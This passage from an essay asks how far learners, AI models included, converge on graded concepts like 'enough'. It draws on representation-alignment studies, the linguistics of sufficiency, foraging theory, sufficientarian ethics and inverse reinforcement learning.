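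This is much like agreeing on an ordering but not on a setting. The likeness is limited, since the distance between two representations is not an amount of water. Also, when Shi and colleagues tested trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, the results contradicted several of its predictions. But the proof does show that two learners could agree perfectly about which cases are more alike and still draw a line in different places.

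Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why models agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They treat each representation as roughly a sum of attributes. A penguin's representation, for example, might combine "bird", "swimmer" and "black and white". Models agree on which attributes an item has but give them different weights, so items that share many attributes are close together in every model, though the exact distances vary.

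Learners that represent situations in the same way are less likely to agree on what is "proportionate" than on what is "enough". Two helpers who notice the same costs but weigh them differently will disagree about which actions are more proportionate, as well as where to set the threshold.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

A thousand pictures may be too few to test fine distinctions, because a picture's nearest neighbour in so small a set is often only loosely related to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. Agreement between a vision network and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. A vision network and a language model can choose different but sensible neighbours. Given a picture of a car, the vision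 network may pick another car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement stayed stable across collection sizes. Shi and colleagues say the fall in agreement comes at least partly from a change of scale, because ten neighbours out of 15 million lie much closer than ten out of a thousand. This is compatible with the models sharing broad categories but differing in the details.

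Koepke and colleagues compared how vision and language models ranked pairs of images by similarity, using a standard set of labelled photographs. Agreement across all pairs was only 51–58% of the level found between two vision models, but it rose to 77–85% for images within a single category, such as one breed of dog. Models can evidently agree fairly well on similarities within a category and still disagree about how images across the whole set relate.

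Researchers also dispute whether more capable models agree more. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the trend levels off among recent models when capability is measured by exams of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied in November, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, that the captions were the problem. The correlation between a language model's score on a general-knowledge exam and its agreement with a vision network was 0.66 with careful, detailed captions and 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions. Cutting the careful captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so the difference came mostly from caption quality. Scores on mathematical word problems did not correlate significantly with agreement.

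*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that some models represent different captions of one scene much more consistently than others do, and that correcting for this changes which models appear to agree best. The upward trend is probably real, but it depends on how much the captions reveal. Even in Herbst and colleagues' work, the best agreement between pictures and text was a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. Like a sparse caption, an instruction such as "Just water the garden" leaves out much of what the owner has in mind.

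### People don't fully agree either

Human languages provide a similar test, since their speakers have much the same brains and live in the same physical world. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages by looking at the words closest in meaning to each one. Words for number, quantity and kinship matched best. Words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well. This is evidence against expecting words for things like trees and dogs to match most reliably, and it suggests that abstract meanings can match well too.

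Thompson and colleagues describe the best-matched domains as having a lot of internal structure. "Three" has a definite place between two and four, and "aunt" has one in a family tree. "Enough" may benefit similarly because it lies between "too little" and "too much". But the method only identifies which words have related meanings, so the result favours a shared ordering without establishing whether speakers agree on how much is enough. Speakers of two languages could relate "enough" to all the same words and still pour different amounts when asked for enough water.

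*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) examined meanings in Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and in 38,500 English essays by native speakers of those languages. Abstract meanings varied more than concrete ones, and meanings of every kind varied with geographical, environmental and cultural distance. The two studies may be compatible if structure matters more than abstractness, since number words are abstract but tightly organised. No system like counting fixes the meaning of "proportionate".

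Speakers of the same language also differ in what they mean by a word. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate how similar things were and which features they had. They found that even common nouns each have at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants of meaning, and that people tended to believe wrongly that others shared their version. An owner who thinks everyone means the same thing by "enough" therefore has no reason to specify how many litres.

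People seem to converge less on the meanings of abstract words. In 2021 Xiaosha Wang and Yanchao Bi compared 20 adults' judgments of how words are related, along with scans of their brain activity, and found more disagreement about more abstract words. *Centroid analysis*, a paper on inferring concepts from free responses, summarises the differences as depending on a word's sensory and descriptive attributes. The sample was small, but the finding fits what Lewis and colleagues saw between languages.

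The "human version" of a concept is often an average of people's ratings. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers who study abstract concepts, warns that averaging hides differences between individuals. A model could match the average closely and still misjudge most of the people it works for.

### Better predictors and human judgment

Some evidence suggests that better predictors resemble people more closely. Huh and colleagues cite work showing that networks share much of their structure with the brain, and that language models arrange colours roughly as human vision does, with larger models matching it more closely. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), their hypothesis directly predicts that larger models and models trained on more varied tasks should match brain activity better.

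Reading times point the other way. People slow down at words they don't expect, so a model's estimate of how surprising each word is should predict how long readers spend on it. The estimate is called surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. A word with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprisal, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that surprisal estimates from larger language models, which predict text better, fitted human reading times worse. The larger models were especially likely to underestimate how long people spend on names. One plausible reason is that a model trained on a large part of the internet can predict obscure names better than any person could. In another 2023 paper, they found that the fit peaked after about two billion words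 or word fragments of training and then declined.

Agreement with people therefore peaked and then fell, and something similar happened in vision. In 2022 Thomas Fel and colleagues compared 84 image-recognition networks with records of which parts of a picture people rely on to recognise an object. Among the most accurate networks, the more accurate ones tended to use less human-like strategies. But when Fel and colleagues trained networks to attend to the parts that people use, those networks became both more human-like and more accurate, so greater accuracy did not require diverging from people.

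Neither result shows that a better predictor lacks the human concept. Reading times partly reflect the limits of human memory and experience, and a model can assign a name high probability while still predicting that most readers would stumble over it. The danger for limit concepts is confusing the model's own predictions with its predictions of what people would expect. A helper that can forecast next week's rain to the millimetre might reasonably water less than any gardener on the street. But if its task was to water as the owner would, it also needs to model what the owner doesn't know about the coming rain.

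### Agreement between learners with the same teachers

Language models are trained on a huge number of sentences in which people say that something was too much, not enough or none of someone's business, so a model that agrees with people about such things may have copied their judgments from its training text. Agreement between two language models is no better as evidence of a natural abstraction, because they were trained on much of the same text.

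A model trained on text can place orange between red and yellow because the people who wrote the text could see. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement without any text, from the colours that occur near one another in photographs. This result depends less on human perception, though people still chose what to photograph and designed cameras to suit human eyes.

Vision and language models have a weaker version of the same problem. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data should produce broad agreement between them. People post pictures of the things they also write about, and sort both into the categories they find useful. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers add a further bias, since they often try to build systems that reason like humans and may keep the designs that do.

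Convergence can be tested without human text by training models to predict an environment directly. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among models trained to predict the same environment. For several pairs of good models, a simple mapping between their representations preserved the ability to plan. Differences in architecture limited the effect, and the models were not fully independent because they all came from one method. A similar test could check whether such models come to represent the point at which further effort is no longer worthwhile.

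Copying may be good enough for practical purposes, since someone who wants an AI to know the human version of "enough" need not care whether it rediscovered the concept or read about it. But a copy inherits the biases of its sources and is less reliable where those sources are scarce. Bangachev and colleagues found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise falls with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as rare has about twice the noise. "Enough" is a very common word, but a local norm, such as one street's understanding about hoses, may not appear in any text.

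### Concepts with no picture and no fixed line

Even if two networks agreed perfectly, we would have some doubt about which concept they shared. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs when the system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light, we can't tell from correlation alone whether the state represents dogs or dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Landau and Keren argue that one has to look at how the rest of the system uses the state.

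"Enough" is unusually prone to this problem. When gardeners are sensible, more water stops helping at roughly the point where people stop pouring. Two models could share an internal state that tracks both points, and no nearest-neighbour measure would reveal which one it stood for. The difference would appear only in a town where everyone overwaters, where one model would stop when the plants had had enough and the other would keep pouring for as long as people there usually do.

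Learners will therefore most likely converge only partially on a concept that is both abstract and graded. Capable learners will probably group clear cases of excess together and often rank them alike, particularly when only one quantity varies. They have less reason to agree on the exact line, or on rankings that weigh one kind of drawback against another. Usama and Chang's exception for arithmetic suggests that learners might agree more closely when success leaves little room to differ. For example, if only a narrow range of water keeps a plant alive, learners that succeed in growing it must give it similar amounts.

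## How much of "enough" is fixed by the world?

Most limits are less strict than those for a plant that dies if it gets slightly too much or too little water, partly because of what the word "enough" means.

### A word with a gap in it

Meier (2003), in *The Meaning of Too, Enough, and So... That*, analysed sentences with "enough" as comparisons between two amounts. One is the amount there is, and the other is the least amount that would make some purpose possible:

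amount present ≥ min {d : with amount d, the purpose is possible}

"Too much" compares the amount present with the greatest amount that still allows the purpose. *When just enough is too much* (Erlewine, 2024) illustrates both "enough" and "too much" with a town that lets people drive from the age of 18 to 70. Fred is old enough to drive once he turns 18, and too old once he has passed 70.

"Enough" alone ordinarily names no quantity, because how much is enough depends on the purpose. Fred may be old enough to drive but not old enough to retire. Speakers often leave the purpose for the listener to supply. Erlewine and Nguyen (2022), in *Ingredients of excess*, describe the same pattern in Vietnamese, where a speaker can call a table *đủ* big (big enough) with or without adding that it has to go in the living room. *sufficiency as relations of enoughness* (2024), a paper on sustainable consumption,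 finds a similar structure in its field, "enough of X regarding Y". It is less clear whether a purpose is always present, even when unstated, a question Humberstone (2006) takes up in *Sufficiency and Exess*.

Even a stated purpose may not settle what counts as enough, because "possible" has several meanings. "Old enough to drive" could mean that Fred's feet reach the pedals or that the town will give him a licence. Erlewine reproduces examples from the linguist Roger Schwarzschild that show English using the same construction for physical and social limits. The sun is too hot to touch because nobody could touch it, while someone may be too young to be married because people think she shouldn't be.

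On Meier's analysis, "enough" sets a minimum but no maximum. The enchanted broom's cauldron had enough water in it when it was full, and it still had enough when the workshop was knee-deep. Erlewine shows why. Anyone who is at least 180 centimetres tall is also at least 170 centimetres tall, so if being at least 170 guarantees that a person can reach the shelf, being at least 180 guarantees it too. Someone who shouts "That's enough!" to a person holding a hose also means that more water would bring nothing worth having. This added meaning turns the minimum into a stopping point, and it depends on preferences and the downsides of adding more, which the minimum doesn't.

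Erlewine disputes part of Meier's account and holds that an amount is enough when it causes the result. In one of his examples, people can be lucky, smart, rich or famous enough to get away with murder, and any one of these will do. The disagreement matters less here than it does to linguists. Under either account, the purpose has to be specified separately, and a learner that has been told the purpose can often work out the rest from how the world behaves.

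### "Enough" in 59 languages

*The construction of excess and sufficiency from a crosslinguistic perspective* (Fortuin, 2013) examines how 59 languages express "too" and "enough". It distinguishes forms dedicated to these meanings, such as English "enough", from expressions with another meaning that convey sufficiency or excess only in context. Many of the latter are general expressions of degree.

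Washo, a language of the Lake Tahoe region, shows that speakers need little grammar to convey an idea like "too hot". Bochnak (2015), in *The Degree Semantics Parameter and cross-linguistic variation*, found that it has no comparatives, no measure phrases like "two metres tall" and no degree adverbs. To convey that a man is taller than a woman, a speaker says that the man is tall and the woman is not tall. In an example Bochnak gives for a different reason, a speaker warns that the stove is hot and that the listener shouldn't touch it. The warning has no word for "too", but a listener would understand that the stove is too hot to touch.

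Warlpiri, spoken in Australia's Northern Territory, lacks the same constructions, according to Bowler's *The status of degrees in Warlpiri*. When Bowler asked for a translation of "My son is 3 feet tall", the speaker said that the son was small. Another answer switched to English to give the height in feet. These findings concern measurement and comparison rather than "enough", and speakers of Washo and Warlpiri can obviously stop pouring when a bucket is full. But people can't state a limit of ten litres without a way to express litres, so there is little reason to expect that version of the concept everywhere.

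Some languages build sufficiency into their verbs. *A multilingual parallel corpus approach to time sufficiency expressions* (Nordrum and Johansson, 2022) discusses the Swedish verbs *hinna*, to have enough time, and *orka*, to have enough energy. English has "dare", which means roughly to have enough courage. Such verbs seem to be quite rare worldwide, but Scandinavian languages and languages around the Baltic have a good number, and Finnish has at least 45. People everywhere run short of time and energy, so need alone can't explain why these verbs cluster in one part of Europe. Speakers of neighbouring languages may have picked up the pattern from each other.

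Fortuin argues that excess and sufficiency are inherently tied to goals, and that languages encode them in ways that reflect this. If that is right, it is good evidence that people share the form of the concept (the least amount that serves a purpose), even where they have no special word for it. It is weaker evidence that the concept is universal, because Fortuin's sample covers only 59 of about seven thousand languages, and researchers who look for ways to say "enough" will tend to find some.

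Vietnamese also separates two kinds of excess that English does not distinguish. Erlewine and Nguyen found that *quá* before an adjective means too much for some purpose, as when a box is too heavy for someone who can lift only 15 kilos. After the adjective, *quá* means that something exceeds a standard and that this would be bad for somebody. Suppose we need a piece of string at least two metres long and find one of two and a half. Speakers reject the sentence that uses *quá* after the adjective to say the string is longer than two metres, because the extra length bothers no one. They would accept it if we had needed a shorter piece.

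Fortuin makes a similar distinction in a passage that Erlewine and Nguyen quote. The greatest acceptable amount may depend on a situation that a larger amount would prevent or, if there is no such situation, on a shared norm. A learner can work out the first kind of limit from the purpose and the facts, but for the second it has to find out what people object to.

### What physics can settle

When the purpose is clear and the only question is what is physically possible, you can often measure how much is enough. On a warm, dry day, a bed of lettuces in full leaf loses roughly 5 millimetres of water from its leaves and soil. A millimetre of water over a square metre is a litre, so a bed of two square metres needs about ten litres to replace the loss. On a cool, cloudy day it might lose 2 millimetres and need only four litres. A learner that had never met a gardener could work out these figures,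 but not the ten litres used in the towns where that amount was only a convention.

The world fixes "enough" less precisely when the purpose is even slightly vague. About 10 milligrams of vitamin C a day will prevent scurvy in an adult. British guidelines recommend 40 milligrams, while American ones recommend 90 for men and 75 for women. Human biology is the same in both countries, and their experts read much the same research, but they chose different aims. The British experts allowed a margin above the amount that prevents scurvy, while the American experts wanted to bring certain white blood cells close to saturation. "Enough vitamin C to be healthy" could describe either aim, so it doesn't determine which number is right.

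The strength of a bridge girder is a physical fact, but girders vary in strength and lorries vary in weight, so no affordable strength is certain to be enough. Engineers have to decide what chance of failure they will accept. EN 1990, the main European standard for structural design, suggests a target for ordinary structures that corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 14,000 over fifty years, and about 1 in 120,000 for structures whose collapse would kill many people. Any competent engineer, human or otherwise, would find the same relation between strength and risk, but that relation doesn't determine how much steel is worth using to save a life.

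This need not make much practical difference. Under the same standard, one way to meet the stricter target is to design for loads about 10% higher, so two engineers could disagree eightfold about the acceptable risk and still build rather similar bridges. People with different aims need nearly the same amount when results improve steeply with the amount, but a small difference in aims can mean a large difference in amount when results improve slowly, as they may when someone waters a lawn to make it a little greener. So the world fixes "enough" most firmly where a small increase in the amount turns failure into success, and a learner could discover where that happens.

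### When to leave a berry bush

Purposes don't have to come from people. An animal eating berries finds them more slowly as the bush empties, and at some point it should move on. In *Optimal Foraging, the Marginal Value Theorem* (1976), the biologist Eric Charnov worked out when. Let g(t) be the amount of food an animal has found after spending time t in a patch, and let T be the time it takes to travel to the next one. If all patches are alike, its average rate of gain over many patches is

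R(t) = g(t) / (t + T)

At the best leaving time, staying slightly longer neither raises nor lowers this average, so the derivative of R is zero. That gives

g'(t) × (t + T) − g(t) = 0

and therefore

g'(t) = g(t) / (t + T)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the animal is finding food at that moment, and the right-hand side is its average rate, counting travel time. The animal should leave when its current rate falls to that average.

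Suppose g(t) = 1 − e^(−t), where 1 is all the food in the patch. The condition simplifies to e^t = t + T + 1. With a travel time of 1, the animal should stay for about 1.15 and eat 68% of the food. With a travel time of 5, it should stay for about 2.09 and eat 88%. Someone who weeds several neighbours' gardens faces the same choice, and should leave more weeds in each if the gardens are close together.

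The two animals follow the same rule but stop at different points. Anyone who knew the patches and the travel time could calculate both points, so neither is a convention. The difference between them is a fact about the world that a better model would predict. Limits can therefore vary from place to place without people or animals having made them up.

The theorem assumes that the animal's purpose is to gain food as fast as possible over the long run. An animal that only has to survive one cold night, or that can see a hawk, should behave differently. An animal may also satisfice, stopping at the first result that is good enough.

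Some animals come close to following Charnov's rule. Male yellow dung flies fertilise more eggs the longer they mate, but with diminishing returns, and finding and guarding a female takes them a little over two and a half hours. Geoffrey Parker and R. A. Stuart calculated in 1976 that the best mating time would be 41 minutes, and the flies averaged about 36. In 1977, Richard Cowie tested great tits by hiding mealworms in pots of sawdust and varying the "travel" time between pots with lids that were easy or hard to remove. The birds stayed longer at each pot when the lids were hard to remove, as Charnov's rule implies.

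Across many species, the direction of the effect is better supported than the exact numbers. Peter Nonacs surveyed 26 studies in 2001 and found that foragers rather consistently stayed in patches too long. Nonacs then used simulations to show that longer stays can make sense for an animal that also has to manage its hunger and the danger of being eaten. That explanation is reasonable, but if biologists can add a new aim whenever an animal leaves at the wrong time, they can call almost any leaving time optimal.

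People behave in much the same way. Luis Pacheco-Cobos and colleagues tracked Nahua mushroom gatherers in Mexico by GPS and reported in 2019 that they left patches at close to the theoretically best time. In an experiment that Sara Constantino and Nathaniel Daw published in 2015, people harvested apples from virtual trees that yielded less with each harvest. A rule that compares the current tree's yield with a running average of rewards fitted their choices better than a standard model of trial-and-error learning, though they still tended to stay at a tree too long.

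Overstaying may persist because it does so little harm. In the example with a travel time of 1, an animal that stays about 30% too long loses only 2% of its average rate, so evolution and experience put little pressure on it to correct the mistake. An animal that used the leaving time suited to the distant patches would lose about 11%, which is easier to notice. Learners that face the same problem may therefore converge on a rough range of leaving times rather than a single one.

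Agreement between dung flies, great tits and mushroom gatherers is stronger evidence than agreement between language models, because these foragers can't have learned the rule from one another or from anything people wrote. But it is evidence only about behaviour, since a fly could match the theorem with an inherited timer and no model of its surroundings. The apple experiment comes closer to showing a concept of "enough", because the participants had to learn the average from experience and seem to have used it to decide when to stop.

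### Enough for a good life

*Sufficiency as relations of enoughness* suggests that these relations can form chains. There may be enough water for the lettuces, enough lettuces for supper and enough supper for the family. Each link supplies a purpose for the one before. If the chain ends in a good enough life, there may be no further purpose for that life to be good enough for.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based a theory of justice on that idea in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He argued that what matters morally is whether everyone has enough, and that if they do, it doesn't matter that some have more than others. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of some resource to stay alive, and there are only forty units. If they share equally, each gets four and everyone dies. If eight people get five units each, those eight live and the other two, who get nothing, die.

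This example is easy because biology fixes the five units needed to survive. But Frankfurt meant much more than survival by "enough". On his account, a person has enough money when they are content with what they have or when it would be reasonable for them to be content. Psychologists could find out whether someone is content, but whether it is reasonable for them to be content is harder to settle, and looks much like the question the theory was supposed to answer.

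Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) separates two claims in Frankfurt's view. The first is that it is important for people to reach the threshold. The second is that once they have, no further distributive principle matters, such as equality or priority for the worse off. Casal accepts that the first claim has some appeal but attacks the second, partly by asking where the threshold lies. If it is low, large inequalities between the rich and people just above the threshold don't count. If it is high, it is hard to explain why lifting someone comfortable over the threshold should matter more than helping people who will remain far below it.

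Richard Arneson makes the more basic objection that any such line is arbitrary. Lives get better by small steps, and no step seems special enough to matter as much as the theory requires. Suppose we can either give one person a tiny improvement that takes them over the line or give a large improvement to someone who will stay below it. A theory that puts the number of people who have enough above all else implies that we should choose the tiny improvement, which is hard to accept wherever the line is.

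Defenders have replied by looking for something that happens at the threshold. Roger Crisp proposed in 2003 that it lies where an impartial observer would stop feeling compassion, and suggested that eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for anyone. This gives a reason for the threshold, but people stop feeling compassion at different points. Robert Huseby (2010) uses two thresholds, one for basic needs and a higher one for contentment. The lower one is fairly easy to base on facts about human bodies, but the higher one has the same difficulty as Frankfurt's.

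Elizabeth Anderson's reply seems to do best on this point because it supplies the missing purpose. On her view, which grew out of a 1999 attack on rival theories of equality, people have enough, roughly, when they can take part in society as equals. That purpose stays the same, but what serves it depends on custom. Adam Smith had noticed this kind of change in the eighteenth century. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, he wrote, but a day labourer in the Europe of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. A learner could find out whether a shirt was enough, but only by studying the customs of the people who would see it.

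In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), Liam Shields gives the threshold a smaller role. He argues that having enough need only change how quickly our reasons to help someone weaken as they become better off. This answers much of Arneson's complaint about tiny improvements, since crossing the line need not make a dramatic difference, but it doesn't locate the line. A defender can add that many useful lines are somewhat arbitrary, and that "enough for a good life" is perhaps no more so than a voting age of 18, which could as well have been 17 or 19, though 4 or 50 would be silly.

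Philosophers have argued about this for almost forty years while broadly agreeing about nutrition, illness and the effects of poverty, so more data on these subjects is unlikely to end the argument. This is some evidence that the threshold, unlike the lettuces' ten litres, isn't fixed by the facts alone, and that where someone puts it depends partly on what they value.

The evidence is only moderate. Philosophers keep disagreeing about some questions that probably have correct answers, so a long dispute may just mean that the question is hard. Much of this dispute is also about what we owe people after they have enough, and two people could disagree about that while setting the same threshold. Nobody on either side thinks that a starving person has enough or that a billionaire lacks it, so they largely agree on how to order the extreme cases. The dispute also doesn't make the participants'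 views hard to learn. Someone who had read them all could predict that Crisp would be satisfied with eighty good years and that Arneson would ask why the threshold shouldn't be eighty-one.

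## Can a learner tell what is enough for someone by watching them stop?

If what counts as enough depends partly on what someone values, a learner has to find out what they value, and the obvious way is to watch them. Suppose a gardener waters a vegetable bed every evening and always stops at about 15 litres. After watching for a hundred evenings, a learner could predict the next evening's amount almost perfectly and still not know whether 15 litres is enough.

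At least four explanations fit the record. The bed may need 15 litres and gain nothing from more. The gardener may be carrying water from a distant tap and decide that more isn't worth the effort. The watering can may hold 15 litres, and the gardener may only have time to fill it once. Or the water may come from a shared rain tank, and a neighbour would object if anyone took more.

These accounts make different predictions once circumstances change. To put figures on this, suppose that in the last three accounts the first litre is worth about 30 pence to the gardener and each further litre is worth a penny less, so that more water stops being worth having only at 30 litres. If carrying costs 15 pence a litre in effort, a gardener who dislikes carrying stops at 15. Treating each account as the whole explanation gives these predictions, in litres:

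| Change | The bed needs 15 | Carrying is tiring | The can is empty | The neighbour would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Carrying takes half the effort | 15 | 22.5 | 15 | 15 |
| A 20-litre can | 15 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| The neighbour is away | 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A hose with free mains water | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The difference matters to a helper who arrives with a hose. If the helper pours 15 litres again when the gardener would have liked 30, a quarter of the benefit is lost. If the helper pours 30 litres on a bed that needed 15, the bed may become waterlogged.

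Watching more evenings of the same kind doesn't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. If two possible worlds produce identical records but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the records will give each answer with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of answering "15" and "30" can't add up to more than one, so in at least one world the procedure is right no more than half the time.

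### Many sets of wants fit the same behaviour

Economists and computer scientists face this problem whenever they try to infer what people want from what they do, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) consider a person who can be in ten situations, with two possible actions in each. By their count, it takes 211 numbers to describe what the person wants, how patient they are and what they expect each action to lead to, but even perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour supplies only 10.

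Most of the 211 concern expectations, and an observer who assumes that people's expectations are accurate can learn those by measuring the world. But the observer still has to assume something about wants, such as how much the person values one particular action in each situation. A wrong assumption can fit the behaviour perfectly. For example, a learner might conclude that the gardener likes walking to the tap and equally dislikes standing beside it. As long as the walk ends at the tap, the two cancel out and don't affect what the gardener does. If someone moves the tap, the learner will expect the gardener to keep walking the old path for enjoyment.

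The same example suggests that a learner could address this problem by watching people after something has changed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that watching a person in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover their wants, up to a constant that affects no choices. Their proof assumes that the person usually picks good options and strays from them in a particular random way. If the gardener behaves this way, a learner that watched before and after enough changes could work out which column of the table was right.

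### Good enough, or the best after costs?

The gardener may also not be weighing costs and benefits at all. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) described people who look through their options until one reaches a level they regard as satisfactory, then take it. A 1956 sequel used the word "satisfice" for this and argued that an animal with simple needs can survive well without comparing all its options.

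Simon's main example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In an appendix, he calculated the best price to hold out for, which equals the amount the seller can expect on average by refusing today's offers and choosing sensibly among later ones. A seller who refuses $14,000 and accepts $16,000 might have made that calculation, or might just feel that $15,000 is a decent price for a house.

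The two also look alike when the cost of continuing is effort. Someone who maximises should keep looking as long as the expected gain from one more option exceeds the effort of examining it. The level u at which they should stop satisfies

∫ (z − u) f(z) dz = c, taken over all z above u

where f(z) describes how common options of value z are and c is the cost of examining one. A person who always stops at u out of habit will make exactly the same choices until f or c changes.

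*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) presents a way to observe the stopping level, which a final choice doesn't reveal. Someone who ends up with a $12 option might have been content with $12, or might have wanted a $20 option but never found one. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) makes the general point that choosing one thing over another shows a preference only if the person knew about both.

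In the experiment, students chose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was written out in words as a string of additions and subtractions, so finding its value took some work. Students could change their selection whenever they liked. The one that counted was the one they held at a random moment within two minutes, and they learned only afterwards when that moment was, so they had a reason to select the best option they had found so far. Each change therefore showed how far their search had got. A student who selected $6, switched to $11 and then pressed "submit" had shown that $6 was not enough and $11 was.

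Of the 76 students, 68 mostly moved from worse options to better ones, as people do when they work out one option at a time. Caplin and colleagues estimated the level at which these students stopped:

| Type of sum | 10 options on the screen | 20 options | 40 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (3 operations) | $9.54 | $11.18 | $15.54 |
| Hard (7 operations) | $6.36 | $9.95 | $10.84 |

A single level for each condition fitted about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78% with hard ones, against 50% for guessing. A rule that students search for a fixed time did much worse, because students who found a good option first tended to stop early.

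The levels fell when the sums were harder, as both theories predict. They also rose with the number of options, which a maximiser's level shouldn't do, because the value of examining one more sum doesn't depend on how many others are on the screen. In an ordinary version of the task, without the random cut-off, the levels for simple sums were $10.05 with 10 options, $11.73 with 20 and $16.38 with 40. If the students were maximising, the equation implies that examining a sum cost them about 32, 21 and 6 cents respectively, and it is hard to see why the same kind of sum would take so much less effort when there were more of them.

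Simon had suggested, as an admittedly vague principle, that the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. That fits both patterns. The random cut-off should also have made a maximiser less demanding as time passed, but Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this. They concluded that the students might be using a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many settings. The distinction between satisficing and maximising may be less sharp elsewhere. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eyes as they chose and found a stopping rule with features of both.

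The students' "enough" had a common form, but its level moved by six dollars when the screen filled up, even though a dollar was worth the same throughout. A learner that had noted "about $10 is enough" would have been badly wrong about the next screen. It would have done better to learn how the level changes with circumstances. The same applies to a learner watching an animal that leaves a berry bush sooner when the next one is close.

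### Wants and mistakes

Watching people in new circumstances helps only if they respond sensibly to the change. Suppose the gardener gets the hose and pours 30 litres. In the table, this counts as evidence that 15 litres was never enough. But people also get careless when water is easy to get, so 15 litres may have been enough all along.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants. They model a person as a set of wants, R, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour, p(R), and any set of wants can fit it if the planner is odd enough.

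A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that it doesn't help. Let −p be the planner that reverses any wants it receives and then does what p would do. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A gardener who wants healthy lettuces and is fairly good at growing them behaves exactly like one who wants the lettuces to die and is equally bad at killing them. The second explanation of this behavior is only a few symbols longer than the first, because it just reverses the signs.

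Some absurd explanations may even be shorter than the sensible one. One is that the gardener wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the gardener wants only to perform exactly these actions and does so perfectly. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself, and these two are barely longer. A sensible explanation also has to specify how biased the gardener is and in which situations.

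The proof assumes that the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is more than a real learner would know. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and they point to how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity can barely distinguish the reversed explanation from the sensible one.

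Nobody would seriously conclude that the gardener hates lettuce. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and that their judgments often agree. They infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and can't be learned from observation alone.

Some of these assumptions can be very modest. If a learner assumes that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, it can rule out the lettuce-hater but not the careless gardener. Someone who wants 15 litres and overdoes it with a hose is still much better than chance at gardening, and so is someone who wanted 30 litres and finally has the means to pour them. To decide between them, the learner needs to know something more specific about how people behave with hoses.

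A learner could find out whether people stop where they mean to by watching them on tasks where it already knows the goal. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning people's biases this way. If the gardener regularly fills a paddling pool past the line when using a hose, the 30 litres on the vegetable bed look more like carelessness. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also used examples with known goals, but trained a network to infer goals directly from behaviour, without modelling biases. On simulated robot tasks, the network inferred goals about as well as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very poor.

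This is a good practical answer, but it requires someone to supply the known goals, and it assumes that people will make the same kinds of mistakes when it matters as they did in the examples. Guessing the biases instead is risky. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that when actions vary continuously, as pouring does, arbitrarily small errors about how someone behaves can cause very large errors about what they want.

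Biases can also help reveal a person's preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so an observer learns nothing about which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward.

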